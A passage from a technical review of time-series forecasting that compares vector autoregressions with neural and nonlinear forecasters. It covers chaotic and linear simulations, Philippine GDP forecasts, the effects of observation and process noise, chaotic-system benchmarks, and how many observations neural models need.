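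The VAR and VANAR both predicted almost no response throughout, whereas the true response stayed near zero for about ten steps and then became large. The small coefficients explain the delay. A shock of 0.1 to $Y$ changes the next value of $X$ by only $0.02 \times 0.1 \times X$, or about 0.001. Chaos then magnifies this difference more than fiftyfold over ten steps. A model would have to be accurate to well below 0.001 to follow it. VANAR forecast more accurately than the VAR but did not reach that level of accuracy.

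Cabanilla and Go suggest that models trained on one undisturbed path learn to be too stable, and that adding random shocks inside the simulated system might help. Their chaotic system did not include such shocks, which are called process noise.

### A linear system that favoured the VAR

They did use process noise in another simulation, a linear VAR with three series and five lags. They trained both models on 100 observations and tested them on the next 20.

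| Series | VANAR, 20 steps | VAR, 20 steps | VANAR, 10 steps | VAR, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $y_1$ | 0.602 | 0.778 | 0.621 | 0.379 |
| $y_2$ | 0.577 | 0.682 | 0.564 | 0.332 |
| $y_3$ | 0.698 | 0.670 | 0.632 | 0.162 |

The VAR was much more accurate over ten steps, but VANAR was more accurate for two of the three series over 20. It is odd for a network to beat a VAR on data that a VAR generated, and the lag order is a likely reason. The Akaike criterion selected 19 lags instead of the true five, so each equation had 57 coefficients and only 81 usable observations. By the formula for estimation error, that adds about 250 per cent of the noise variance to the squared error of one-step forecasts, compared with 19 per cent for five lags. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about a well-specified VAR, and weaker still about a Bayesian one, which would have shrunk the distant lags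 almost to zero.

For a shock of 0.1 to $y_2$, VANAR also predicted the response of $y_1$ more accurately than the VAR, with an RMSE of 0.020 against 0.029. But its predicted path was a steady fluctuation slightly above zero, and a nearly flat path can easily have a lower error than a badly overfitted VAR.

### Forecasts of the Philippine economy

The macroeconomic test used nine quarterly series from 1992 to 2018: GDP growth, inflation, employment, an interest rate, the bank lending rate, money supply, government spending, remittances from abroad and industrial production. Cabanilla and Go trained the models on data to the end of 2017 and forecast year-on-year GDP growth for the four quarters of 2018. VANAR's RMSE was 0.098 and the VAR's was 0.336. (In one place the text gives 0.336 for both, evidently by mistake.)

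An RMSE ratio of 0.29 is unusually low for macroeconomic forecasting, where gains of a few per cent are normal, but this one comes from only four quarters of one calm year, when growth stayed between about 6 and 7 per cent. If two models were equally accurate, with independent Gaussian errors, the second's RMSE over four quarters would still be at least 3.4 times the first's about 2 per cent of the time. Errors within one year also tend to be similar, so four quarters contain less information than four independent observations.

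The models also used different inputs. The VAR used all nine series with four lags, a constant and a trend, so each equation had 38 coefficients to estimate from about 100 usable quarters. VANAR used money supply, government spending and remittances to forecast growth. A VAR with growth and those three series would need only 18 coefficients per equation. By the earlier formula, this would cut the added estimation error from about 62 to 22 per cent of the noise variance. Some of VANAR's advantage may therefore come from a better choice of inputs, which would have helped the linear model too.

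Cabanilla and Go chose VANAR's inputs with their Granger causality test, which, as they define it, compares errors on the test data, so the choice involved leakage. They also chose the VAR's lag order, constant and trend by trying different versions on the test data, so both models had an unfair advantage. But the VAR always kept all nine series, while VANAR could drop those that did not help in the four test quarters. A fair comparison would choose inputs using earlier data, give both models the same options and repeat the forecast over many years.

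Cabanilla and Go then used the fitted VANAR to ask how growth responds to monetary and fiscal policy. Money supply and government spending enter the model as logarithms, and each shock raised one of these logarithms by 1. If they are natural logarithms, the shock multiplies money supply or government spending by about 2.7 in a single quarter. The data contain no change like that, so the network's response may be arbitrary. Cabanilla and Go read the results as some support for the theory that money has no long-run effect on output, and as evidence that government spending has a lasting effect, but the shocks are too extreme for the experiment to support either conclusion.

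Their one-step forecasts of two monthly series are somewhat better evidence. They compared the univariate version of VANAR with SARIMA (a seasonal linear model), TBATS (a form of exponential smoothing that handles seasonal patterns) and an automatically configured network with one hidden layer. The table shows each model's RMSE relative to persistence.

| Model | Inflation, 13 months | Tourist arrivals, 24 months |
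|---|---|---|
| Univariate VANAR | 0.704 | 0.567 |
| SARIMA | 0.744 | 0.935 |
| TBATS | 0.808 | 0.892 |
| One-hidden-layer network | 0.954 | 0.726 |

For inflation, VANAR's error over 13 months was only 5 per cent lower than SARIMA's. VANAR ran without its autoencoder in this test, so it was an ordinary neural autoregression with three lags. The other neural network's error was higher than VANAR's by about six times the gap between VANAR and SARIMA. How the network was built and trained therefore mattered more here than whether the model was linear.

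The gain on tourist arrivals was larger. However, arrivals are strongly seasonal, so last month's value is a poor forecast, and it is surprising that SARIMA improved on it by less than 7 per cent. A forecast that repeated the value from the same month a year earlier would have been a useful check. Neither test included a VAR, so they cannot show whether VANAR makes better use of several related series than a VAR does.

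### Later work

No one appears to have published a replication of VANAR, but later researchers have combined networks and VARs in other ways. *Deep Vector Autoregression for Macroeconomic Data* (2021) also fits a separate network to each equation. Polito and Zhang (2022), in *Tackling Large Outliers in Macroeconomic Data with Vector Artificial Neural Network Autoregression*, keep the equations linear at any given time but let networks change the coefficients and error variances. A stability constraint stops their forecasts from exploding.

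*Granger causality detection in high-dimensional systems using feedforward neural networks* (Calvo-Pardo, Mancini and Olmo, 2021) develops a two-stage procedure that first selects the number of hidden units. *A Neural Network-VAR for Long-Term Forecasting* (Barro, Basso and colleagues, 2025) combines a network with a VAR to forecast the long-term effects of monetary policy in the euro area. More recent interest has moved towards other kinds of network, and Chen and Wang centre their review on transformers, pretrained forecasters and diffusion models. Diffusion models forecast by gradually turning random noise into plausible future paths.

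## How noise changes the comparison

Cabanilla and Go ran each noisy scenario with a single noise draw, and some of their errors fell below the noise floor, so their results cannot show whether nonlinear models keep their advantage when the data are noisy. The logistic map is a better starting point because the effect of noise on it has an exact formula. Without noise, the true map forecasts the series perfectly, while the best linear forecast is a constant.

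### The logistic map with observation noise

Let $x$ be the current true value and $F(x) = 4x(1-x)$ the next one. The forecaster sees only $x + e$, where the measurement error $e$ is Gaussian with standard deviation $s$. Putting this reading into the true map gives an error of

$$F(x+e) - F(x) = 4e(1-2x) - 4e^2 .$$

When we square this and average, $(1-2x)^2$ contributes 1/2, $e^2$ contributes $s^2$, $e^4$ contributes $3s^4$, and the term in $e^3$ vanishes. The mean squared error is therefore

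$$8s^2 + 48s^4 .$$

The constant forecast has a mean squared error of 1/8 at any noise level. The true map reaches the same error when $s$ is about 0.12, a third of the signal's standard deviation. At higher noise levels, applying the true map to readings that haven't been corrected for noise gives a larger error than the constant forecast.

It helps to refit the map to the noisy readings. The best quadratic function of a noisy reading keeps only a fraction $b$ of the true map's curvature, where

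$$b = \frac{1}{1 + 64s^2 + 256s^4} ,$$

and its mean squared error is $(1-b)/8$, which is always below 1/8. At $s = 0.12$, $b$ is about one half, so the refitted map halves the constant's squared error at the very noise level where the true map has lost its whole advantage. The table gives the RMSE of both maps relative to the constant forecast, with the true next value as the target and unlimited data for the refit.

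| Noise, relative to the signal's standard deviation | True map | Refitted quadratic |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| 20% | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| 30% | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| 50% | 1.54 | 0.83 |
| 100% | 3.74 | 0.96 |

A network trained on noisy inputs also learns a flatter function. If it minimises squared error, it approaches the average of $F$ over the true values that could have produced the reading, weighted by their probability. With $s = 0.12$, it should forecast about 0.94 after a reading of 0.5, where the true map gives 1, and about 0.2 after a reading of 0, where the true map gives 0. A reading of −0.1 can only come from noise, and applying the true map to it gives a forecast of −0.44, a value the series never takes. The flatter function describes the system less well but forecasts better from noisy readings, so the network's accuracy degrades more slowly.

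A network that takes several past readings as input can also learn to filter out some of the noise. *Model-free prediction of noisy chaotic time series by deep learning* (2017) reports that an LSTM trained only on noisy observations predicted the underlying noise-free system well. In longer forecasts, the true path stayed inside the network's 95 per cent interval for up to 500 time steps. According to *A projected nonlinear state-space model for forecasting time series signals* (2023), most deep-learning forecasters do not model a hidden state separately from its noisy record, so the network has to learn this filtering from data.

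Noise on the logistic map shrinks the nonlinear advantage, which can disappear in a short sample but never does with unlimited data. When the noise is as strong as the signal, the refitted quadratic explains only about 4 per cent of the variance of the next reading. Based on the earlier comparison of 8 and 60 effective parameters, a flexible model would need about 1,370 observations to benefit from such a small gain, compared with about 110 when the noise is 30 per cent of the signal's standard deviation.

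### Process noise and linear extrapolation

Process noise leaves the inputs exact, so the true map still gives the best one-step forecast, with the shock as its only error, and training does not favour a flatter map. If each shock has a standard deviation 30 per cent as large as the signal's, the true map's one-step RMSE is about 0.29 times that of a constant forecast, ignoring shocks that would push the series outside the range from 0 to 1. With observation noise of the same size and noisy readings as the target, the ratio for the refitted quadratic is 0.69.

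The advantage fades quickly at longer horizons. The map multiplies the variance of a small shock by eight on average each step. Two steps ahead, even a forecaster who knows the rule and the exact current value has a relative RMSE of about 0.88. Process noise therefore has little effect on what a network can learn, but it sharply limits how far ahead the network can make useful forecasts.

Noise also hurts linear models that rely on smoothness. The three-lag formula given earlier, $3y_{t-1} - 3y_{t-2} + y_{t-3}$, continues a smooth curve almost perfectly, but if each reading has an independent error of variance $s^2$, these errors add up to a forecast error of variance $(9 + 9 + 1)s^2 = 19s^2$. The matching five-lag formula multiplies the noise variance by 251. Gross notes that noise puts a lower limit on the one-step training error, so finer sampling eventually stops helping. Fitting by least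 squares to noisy data produces smaller weights that average over the readings, which makes a fitted VAR less sensitive to noise than the exact formula but also less accurate than it was on clean data.

### Fixed and learned nonlinear terms

Azimov and colleagues tested whether learned nonlinear features work better than fixed ones on noisy data. They compared their adaptive NVAR, which has a small tanh network alongside the linear terms, with the quadratic NVAR, a reservoir computer and a hybrid reservoir that also received a slightly wrong version of the system's equations. They tested the models on Mackey–Glass, the three-variable Lorenz system (Lorenz-63) and a 100-variable version of Lorenz-96, a simplified model of the atmosphere around a circle of latitude.

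The added observation noise was Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 10, 20 or 30 per cent of the clean signal's. Each level had three noise draws, and models with random starting weights or connections were trained ten times each. The table shows the noise-free RMSE for 100-step forecasts.

| Model | Mackey–Glass | Lorenz-63 |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive NVAR | 0.0133 | 0.0610 |
| Quadratic NVAR | 0.0729 | 0.0102 |
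| Reservoir computer | 0.0318 | 0.4207 |
| Hybrid reservoir | 0.0686 | 0.6384 |

The quadratic model performed best on noise-free Lorenz-63 because the system's equations contain only linear terms and products of two variables. It also has an exact formula for its best weights, whereas the adaptive model is trained gradually and may not reach its best fit. On Mackey–Glass, whose equation contains a tenth power and a long delay, the quadratic model performed worst.

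Noise reversed the models' ranking on Lorenz-63. Even the lowest noise level raised the quadratic model's error from 0.0102 to 0.9183. If Azimov and colleagues scaled the data to unit variance, a constant forecast would have had an error of about 1, so the quadratic model was barely more accurate than a constant. The adaptive model had the lowest error in nearly every noisy comparison on Lorenz-63, and at every noise level and horizon on Mackey–Glass.

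Their explanation starts from what multiplication does to measurement errors:

$$(x_i + e_i)(x_j + e_j) = x_i x_j + x_i e_j + x_j e_i + e_i e_j .$$

Multiplying noisy inputs produces errors that scale with the signal, plus a product of the two errors. For a Gaussian input with mean zero and unit variance, squaring raises the ratio of noise variance to signal variance from $s^2$ to $2s^2 + s^4$. With 30 per cent noise ($s = 0.3$), the ratio rises from 9 to about 19 per cent. Ridge regression can give the noisy products less weight, but it cannot replace them with better features.

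The tanh function, by contrast, has a slope of at most one and a bounded output, so a large input error cannot produce an arbitrarily large feature. This makes the result plausible but does not prove the explanation. The bound on the network's sensitivity also depends on its weights, which training can make large, and the slope of a square is bounded too if its input stays within a limited range.

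The number of lags may be another reason. Extra lags help to average out observation noise, but they add many terms to a quadratic model. With 30 lags of three variables, it has 4,095 squares and products, about as many as the 4,000 or so training observations for Lorenz-63. The problem is far worse on Lorenz-96, where the quadratic model ran out of memory. Azimov and colleagues also judged that tuning the reservoirs there would take too much computation, so only the adaptive model has results. Its 100-step error rose from 0.16 without noise to about 0.33 with 10 per cent noise and 0.62 with 30 per cent.

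The study left out the linear VAR, which is a serious gap because the adaptive model's robustness may come partly from its linear terms, and a VAR with the same lags might have matched it at the highest noise level. The Lorenz-63 test also used only 500 points of one path, which allows about 40 overlapping 100-step forecasts. The whole dataset is noisy, including the test values, but the paper reports no noise floor, so it is unclear how much of each error a better model could have removed.

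### Benchmarks across many chaotic systems

In a wider comparison, simple nonlinear methods lost most of their advantage under noise but often still forecast better than neural networks. Schötz, White and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning for Predicting Chaotic Systems*, trained a range of models on 10,000 observations of the Lorenz system, with and without observation noise. They repeated each experiment 100 times, with new starting points and new noise.

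Their score is the average, over all points in the forecast, of the largest error up to that point, measured in standard deviations and capped at 1. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a constant forecast scores about 1.

| Method | No noise | Observation noise |
|---|---|---|
| Sixth-degree polynomial | 0.000007 | 0.75 |
| Polynomial NVAR with ridge penalty | 0.00004 | 0.63 |
| Quadratic fit to a smooth curve through the data | 0.010 | 0.54 |
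| Reservoir computer | 0.067 | 0.65 |
| Feed-forward network | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| Copying what followed the closest past state | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Transformer | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, just over 1 per cent of each variable's own standard deviation. But the observations were so close together that the noise in the difference between consecutive readings of the first variable was about a third as large as the typical true change. Noise that looks negligible on a graph can therefore be large relative to the changes a model learns from.

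Noise also changed which method ranked first. The sixth-degree polynomial was first on clean data but fifteenth on noisy data, because its extra terms fitted the noise. The quadratic method, which matches the form of the Lorenz equations, rose from seventh to first. It did badly with or without noise on a modified system whose equations were not quadratic, so its success depends on knowing the form of the equations.

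Schötz and colleagues started all these forecasts from the exact current state, even when the training data were noisy, to separate learning the rule from estimating the state. An economic forecaster has to do both, so noise would do more damage in practice. The researchers also tried fewer settings for methods that needed more compute, which may have worsened the large networks' results.

The next test added process noise to 133 chaotic systems, with 1,000 training observations each. The best median score, where lower is better, rose from 0.004 without noise to 0.73 with it. Neural networks moved up the ranking, with the gated recurrent unit (a type of recurrent network) rising from sixteenth to second and the transformer from twenty-ninth to fourth. But the margins were tiny. A reservoir computer led with 0.73, the gated recurrent unit scored 0.75, and the polynomial NVAR, which had ranked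 second on clean data, scored 0.77.

These numbers are hard to interpret without a noise floor. Random shocks also affected the test paths, so a score of 0.73 could mean that the leading models were all close to the best possible forecast or that they had all failed to learn the rule. Some of the noisy systems also behaved strangely. In an ecological model, the noise caused oscillations that exceeded $10^{100}$ and were easier to forecast than the original series.

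An older benchmark is more favourable to neural networks. Gilpin (2021), in *Chaos as an interpretable benchmark for forecasting and data-driven modelling*, compared 16 forecasters on 131 chaotic systems. The forecasters included ARIMA, a linear model that predicts a single series from its past values and past forecast errors. With noise at 20 per cent of each variable's standard deviation, all the main methods became less accurate, but the deep networks still performed very well. The random forest, which averages many decision trees, became noticeably less accurate. A simple regression on sine and cosine waves did better than several more sophisticated models. When noise dominated the signal, the differences between the models narrowed.

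Some of these tests used only 150 training points, so they show that a network can do well on a short record. However, the series were smooth, with 15 points in each typical cycle, and Gilpin suggests that networks benefit because such series are more regular than industrial or environmental data. ARIMA also cannot use the links between series, so beating it does not show that a network would beat a VAR.

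Tuning may have mattered even more. *Model scale versus domain knowledge in statistical forecasting of chaotic systems* (2023), a follow-up with 24 methods, found that large neural models performed best and that ARIMA and linear models did comparatively well among the classical methods. Schötz and colleagues reran essentially the same NVAR on the noise-free systems with more thorough tuning, and its median score improved from 0.80 to 0.005. They took the results for the follow-up's purely linear models from its published forecasts, which cover only clean data. Their noisy tests included no separate linear model, although their own polynomial models could be linear if degree one was selected.

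### Denoising a macroeconomic panel

If noise is the main obstacle, removing it before fitting the model should help. *Model-agnostic noise reduction for high-dimensional time series data* (Wouters and Diks, 2026) develops a way to do this when a few common factors drive many series. The method assumes that the signal is predictable from its past and the noise is not. Such noise has no covariance with its own past, so covariances between different dates show the directions in which the signal moves.

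Projecting the data onto those directions removes the noise outside them. The method then uses the removed noise to estimate the noise that remains. For example, if one series is $x + e$ and another is only $e$, subtracting the second from the first recovers $x$ exactly. With many series, a regression finds the best combination to subtract.

In simulations the method worked very well. The standard design had 50 series, 400 periods and four factors that followed a VAR with two lags. Observation noise made up 20 per cent of the total variance. Wouters and Diks also gave the noise floor for a one-step forecast as a share of the total variance,

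$$\lambda + (1-\lambda)q ,$$

where $\lambda$ is the share of observation noise and $q$ is the share of the factors' variance that comes from new shocks. With $q$ between 0.05 and 0.25, the floor lies between 24 and 40 per cent. As the sample grew, the error of a VAR on the denoised data approached this floor, and it was lower than with simple projection or raw data. In short and very noisy samples, however, denoising could move the data further from the true signal.

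The gain disappeared on real data. Wouters and Diks applied three versions of the procedure to 20 FRED-MD series on output, income and industrial production, and forecast one month ahead with a VAR. They left out each year from 1960 to 2024 in turn and estimated the model on the rest.

| Denoising method | Variance kept as signal | Mean squared error (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Projection using same-month covariances | 78% | 22.90 (11.29) |
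| Projection using covariances across months | 74% | 22.36 (10.83) |
| New method | 46% | 23.47 (10.87) |

The new method classified far more of the data as noise, but its forecasts were no better than those of the first projection, which removed no noise on average in the simulations. The three methods had similar errors in most years. If the figures are sums over the 20 series, each with a variance of 1, a constant forecast would have scored about 20, which none of the VARs beat on average. A few extreme years probably dominate the averages, because the standard errors are large.

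Wouters and Diks think the likely reason is that the economy does not follow a small VAR with unpredictable noise on top. Using monthly changes may be part of the problem. If the level of a series contains independent measurement errors, each error enters one month's change with a plus sign and the next month's with a minus sign. The noise in consecutive changes then has a correlation of −0.5, so the method would treat some of it as signal.

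The test's design also limits what we can conclude from it. Training on later years to forecast earlier ones is leakage, although all three methods had the same advantage. Because the methods' errors rose and fell together, the standard error of the difference between methods would have been much more informative than their separate standard errors. The study used only linear forecasts, so a neural network might still have gained from the denoised data.

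### Designing a noise test

Researchers have to state which kind of noise a test uses and which values it affects, because noise in the training inputs, the starting state and the test values makes forecasting harder in different ways. The noise should also be about as strong as in the intended application. Azimov and colleagues' strongest noise had a standard deviation 30 per cent of the signal's, so it made up only 8 per cent of the recorded variance. The new denoising method classified 54 per cent of the macroeconomic panel's variance as noise. If that is roughly right, the noise has a standard deviation 1.08 times the signal's, and a macroeconomic test should include noise at least as strong as the signal.

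Several draws are necessary because models can differ by chance. With three draws, the average difference between two models must be about 2.5 times the standard deviation of the differences to be significant at the 5 per cent level. Retraining a network ten times on the same data does not help, since it measures only the effect of the starting weights. Schötz and colleagues found that 100 repetitions fixed each method's rank to within two or three places, while with ten, most methods were hard to tell apart. All models should use the same draws, so that the analysis can use the difference in error on each one.

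In a simulation, the tester can calculate the noise floor from the true equations. For process noise, the tester starts many runs from the true current state, each with different random shocks. The average of the runs is the best forecast, and their spread gives the floor. For observation noise, a particle filter can first estimate the current state. It moves many candidate states forward with the true equations and gives more weight to those that fit the readings.

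The useful measure is then the share of the possible improvement that the network achieves:

$$\frac{\text{MSE}_{\text{VAR}} - \text{MSE}_{\text{network}}}{\text{MSE}_{\text{VAR}} - \text{floor}} .$$

Suppose the VAR's mean squared error is 1.10, the network's is 1.06, and noise would leave even a perfect forecaster with 1.00. The network has then closed 40 per cent of the gap between the VAR and a perfect forecaster, even though its relative RMSE of 0.98 looks like almost no gain.

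The linear baseline should be a VAR with shrinkage that allows long lags. The tester should choose its lag order and penalty on noisy validation data, with as much effort as for the network. Including a linear system also helps check the tuning. A well-tuned VAR should win there or come very close, so if a network clearly beats it, the VAR needs better tuning before the results on nonlinear systems are informative.

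## How many observations a neural forecaster needs

The number of observations a neural forecaster needs depends on the noise, the number of inputs and the strength of the nonlinearity. In the earlier comparison of 8 and 60 effective parameters, the threshold for the same flexible model ranged from 170 to 5,270 observations. Experiments can replace that comparison's assumptions with a learning curve, which plots a model's forecast error against the length of its training record on a fixed task.

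The curve also helps explain why a model forecasts badly. If the error is still falling as the record gets longer, the model needs more data. If the error has levelled off well above the noise floor, more data of the same kind will not help, and the problem is in the model or its training.

Few studies compare how forecast accuracy changes with sample size for networks and linear models. Cabanilla and Go varied the sample size, but they used a different segment of a chaotic series for each size.

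### An early claim about small, noisy samples

*Neural Networks In Business Time Series Forecasting* (Zhao, 2009) cites a 1991 simulation by Leorey Marquez and colleagues as evidence that networks perform best when noise is high and observations are few. If that were true in general, the argument from estimation error would be wrong.

However, *Neural Networks in Forecasting and Decision Making* (Hill and Remus, 1992), by two of the simulation's co-authors, explains that the simulation generated data from linear, log-linear and reciprocal relationships and compared a network with a regression that already had the right form. The simulation did not test forecasting, and its benchmark was not a VAR. The network came within 2 per cent of the regression's mean absolute percentage error (the average miss as a percentage of the actual value). A network can hardly beat a regression of the right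 form, so "best" probably means closest to the regression.

Marquez (1992), in *Function approximation using neural networks*, repeated the comparison on a larger scale. In one experiment the true relationship was a straight line, and the networks were trained on 15, 30 or 60 points. Each network started with 21 weights and biases, more than the number of points in the smallest sample, and was then pruned during training. The table shows the percentage errors of the network and then the regression on noise-free test points, averaged over 100 samples. Noise made up about 70 per cent of the variance at the high level, 40 at the medium and 10 at the low.

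| Observations | High noise | Medium noise | Low noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 11.3 / 10.3 | 8.0 / 6.3 | 4.5 / 2.4 |
| 30 | 8.4 / 8.4 | 5.1 / 4.7 | 2.7 / 1.7 |
| 60 | 7.4 / 7.2 | 4.1 / 3.8 | 1.7 / 1.2 |

The network came closest to the regression when noise was high. With 60 points, its error was 4 per cent higher than the regression's at high noise and 47 per cent higher at low noise. The gap was smaller at high noise because noise made the regression's estimates less accurate too. The network itself was more accurate on cleaner data. The claim about small samples does not hold here, since the gap was widest with 15 points at every noise level.

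The choice of error measure can also make a network look better than it is on noisy data. In another of Marquez's experiments, with two inputs and high noise, the network beat the true regression on noisy test points (15.0 against 16.4 per cent) but lost on noise-free ones (8.0 against 5.5). Percentage error can produce this reversal because it favours forecasts that are too low. If the outcome is equally likely to be 50 or 150, a forecast of 100 has an average error of 67 per cent, and a forecast of 50 has an average error of 33 per cent. Squared error would not produce the reversal on average, because independent test noise adds the same amount to both models' scores.

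Forecasters learn more from comparing a network with a linear model of the wrong form. Marquez made this comparison using 60 points from a quadratic relationship. The errors on noise-free test points were as follows.

| Noise | Network | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| High | 66.9% | 15.3% |
| Medium | 46.9% | 8.2% |
| Low | 5.1% | 5.0% |

The straight line was far more accurate than the network except at low noise, where the two were equally accurate. Small true values can inflate percentage errors, so the gap may look larger than it would in RMSE. Still, 60 observations were too few for this network to benefit from a real nonlinearity, even with a single input.

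In small samples, outliers raised the network's error more than the regression's. Marquez added a single outlier, four standard deviations above its expected value, to samples of 60 observations from the linear relationship. At medium noise, the network's error on noise-free points rose by 54 per cent and the regression's by 7 per cent. With two such outliers, the network's error more than doubled, while the regression's rose by a quarter. A few extreme months, such as those of 2020, could similarly raise the error of a network trained on a short macroeconomic record.

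The networks' accuracy depended on how they were trained as well as on sample size. Marquez attributes the 1991 networks' difficulty with the logarithmic relationship to their fixed learning rate and momentum, two settings that control the size of each training step. In the later experiments, which adjusted the learning rate during training, the networks' errors on logarithmic data were mostly within two percentage points of the true regression's.

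### Results from time series

Zhang, Patuwo and Hu (2001) simulated nonlinear series in *A simulation study of artificial neural networks for nonlinear time-series forecasting*, varying the sample size and the number of inputs and hidden units. They found that networks modelled these series better than traditional linear methods did, and that larger samples reduced overfitting. The number of inputs mattered much more than the number of hidden units. A companion study, *An investigation of neural networks for linear time-series forecasting*, found that networks could also forecast linear series competently, often with very simple structures.

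Results on real series were mixed. In 1996, Hill, O'Connor and Remus compared networks with six traditional methods on 111 business and economic series. Networks were more accurate on monthly and quarterly data but only comparable on annual data, which usually have fewer observations. Zhao tried to replicate the study and found the same pattern, but with much smaller gains. Faraway and Chatfield, in *Time series forecasting with neural networks*, fitted various networks to a well-known series of airline passenger numbers. Some fits did not converge or stopped at a poor solution, and a network that fitted the past well could still forecast badly.

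Even a long record may contain too few observations in the right places. Thielbar and Dickey (2011), in *Neural Networks for Time Series Forecasting*, studied about the smallest neural autoregression possible, with one lag, one hidden unit and a direct linear path:

$$y_t = \alpha + \rho\, y_{t-1} + \lambda \tanh\big(\gamma(y_{t-1} - c)\big) + \varepsilon_t .$$

The model has only five coefficients, and each simulated series had 1,000 observations, more than the 807 months in FRED-MD. Yet the fit often failed to converge, even when it started from the true values. Some of the estimates that did converge were near ±100, far outside the range of the true coefficients.

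One difficulty is the coefficient $c$, which sets the level at which the curve bends. If the series rarely comes near that level, the data contain almost no information about the bend. In a Gaussian series of 807 monthly values, only about 18 would exceed a level two standard deviations above the mean, and only about one would exceed a level three standard deviations above it. For many of the simulated series, the relationship between successive values was nearly a straight line, and a linear autoregression fitted almost as well as the true model.

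### A VAR and two networks against an oracle

*Towards Realistic Models of Change* (Beretta, 2026) compared a VAR with three forecasters from 2023 and an oracle that uses the true equations to make the best possible forecast. The three forecasters were DLinear, a linear model that splits a series into a trend and a remainder, and TiDE and TSMixer, which are neural networks built from ordinary feed-forward layers.

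One simulated system describes loan applicants. It has seven variables, including income, savings and credit score, with effects that last up to four periods. The other system has two variables and one lag, and one variable stabilises the other, as in controlling a pendulum. The table shows mean absolute errors over ten runs.

| System and horizon | Training observations | Oracle | VAR | DLinear | TiDE | TSMixer |
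|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, 1 step | 100 | 0.004 | 0.008 | 0.009 | 0.011 | 0.014 |
| Loans, 1 step | 500 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.011 | 0.014 |
| Loans, 10 steps | 100 | 0.014 | 0.055 | 0.055 | 0.094 | 0.139 |
| Loans, 10 steps | 500 | 0.014 | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.093 | 0.135 |
| Pendulum, 1 step | 100 | 0.042 | 0.043 | 0.043 | 0.218 | 0.217 |
| Pendulum, 1 step | 500 | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.218 | 0.217 |
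| Pendulum, 10 steps | 100 | 0.399 | 0.420 | 0.440 | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| Pendulum, 10 steps | 500 | 0.399 | 0.401 | 0.405 | 1.43 | 1.43 |

Both systems are linear, so the VAR has the right form and the networks have no nonlinearity to exploit. Even so, 100 observations were too few for the VAR on the loans data, where its ten-step error was about four times the oracle's. By the earlier formula, estimation error in a VAR with four lags of seven variables adds roughly 40 per cent of the noise variance to a one-step forecast with 100 observations and 6 per cent with 500. The VAR's errors fell accordingly, and with 500 observations they were almost equal to the oracle's.

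The networks' errors hardly changed with five times as many observations, which should have removed about four fifths of their excess squared error if the main problem had been a lack of data. On the pendulum, whose rule has only two coefficients per equation, their one-step error stayed at about five times the oracle's. The cause is therefore probably their design or training. For example, training may have stopped before the networks had learned the rule. These two networks were poor substitutes for a VAR on linear data, but the experiment cannot show how many observations a well-trained network would need.

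The networks' failure is more striking because they had data beyond the training record. Beretta set aside 300 further observations of the loans system and 100 of the pendulum to decide when to stop training and which settings to use. A forecaster with only 100 observations in total would have to take the validation data from those 100, leaving fewer for training.

### Modelling persistence outside the network

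The number of inputs is one part of the requirement that a forecaster can control. With ten hidden units, one more lag of three series adds 30 weights to a network. Jensen and Koopman (2026), in *Neural networks for nonlinear regression with serially correlated disturbances*, save inputs by letting the network model only the nonlinear relationship, while a small linear model handles the persistence of its errors. In the simplest case,

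$$y_t = f(x_t) + u_t, \qquad u_t = \varphi u_{t-1} + e_t ,$$

where $x_t$ contains the explanatory variables, $f$ is a network and $e_t$ is an unpredictable shock. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

$$y_t = \varphi y_{t-1} + f(x_t) - \varphi f(x_{t-1}) + e_t .$$

With two explanatory variables, an ordinary network would have to learn this as a general function of five inputs. Jensen and Koopman's method only has to estimate the number $\varphi$ and a function of two inputs. They also allow the error to depend on earlier shocks, and an ordinary network would need infinitely many lags to reproduce that dependence exactly.

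The method was tested on simulated series of 250 to 5,000 observations, with signal-to-noise ratios from 0.05 to 1. The true function was either a smooth hump or a wavy surface. In each series, 60 per cent of the observations were used for estimation, 20 per cent to decide when to stop training and 20 per cent for testing. The shortest series therefore left only 150 observations for estimating the network.

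The neural network estimated the hump reasonably well even from short series with a weak signal, at least away from the edges of the data. The wavy surface needed more observations, so the number required clearly depends on the function's complexity. But the plots show the average of 100 estimated surfaces, in which individual errors partly cancel. A forecaster has only one sample, and the estimate from it could be much worse than the average.

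The new method forecast more accurately than networks with lagged inputs in most of the simulations, but the simulated series had exactly the error structure that the method assumes, which favoured it. A network with ten lags of every variable, or 32 inputs, did worse than networks with fewer lags. In another test, the data followed a rule with two lags of every variable, which favoured a network with those lags. The method was usually almost as accurate as that network, and fell behind mainly when the signal was strong and the sample large.

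All eight rival models in the main simulations were networks, and the forecasts used the current values of the explanatory variables. The results therefore show that modelling persistence separately can reduce the amount of data a forecaster needs, but they do not show that a network beats a VAR at these sample sizes. Jensen and Koopman compared their method with linear models on real cloud cover data, and the gains were largest in mountain areas. Each location had 5,370 daily observations, nearly seven times as many as the monthly macroeconomic record contains.

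### Training on a short record

**Early stopping** ends training when the error on validation data stops improving. The effect is easiest to see in a linear model that starts with all coefficients at zero. After $s$ training steps of size $\eta$, the model has learned the fraction

$$1 - (1 - \eta d^2)^s$$

of the least-squares coefficient on a principal component with variance $d^2$. With $\eta = 0.1$ and 20 steps, this is 88 per cent for a component with variance 1, but only 10 per cent for one with variance 0.05. A model with ten strong components and fifty weak ones would then have about 15 effective parameters, including the intercept, instead of 61. The formula is not exact for a network, but training that starts from small weights has a similar effect. Jensen and Koopman found that early stopping made the size of the network relatively unimportant, except that very narrow networks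 tended to do worse.

Early stopping requires validation data, which leaves fewer observations for training. With 50 validation observations and Gaussian errors, the measured mean squared error has a standard error of about 20 per cent, so chance can affect the stopping point. Zhao had this problem in the replication, where the original study's stopping rules gave highly variable results. After choosing the number of steps, a forecaster can recover some of the lost information by retraining on the combined training and validation data.

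A direct linear path, as in an NVAR, also reduces the number of observations needed. With a penalty on the nonlinear weights, only the nonlinear part has to improve the forecast enough to justify its extra parameters. In the earlier example, where the nonlinear part's variance was 10 per cent of the noise variance, cutting the extra parameters from 52 to five would reduce the requirement from about 590 observations to about 70, if five can capture the nonlinearity.

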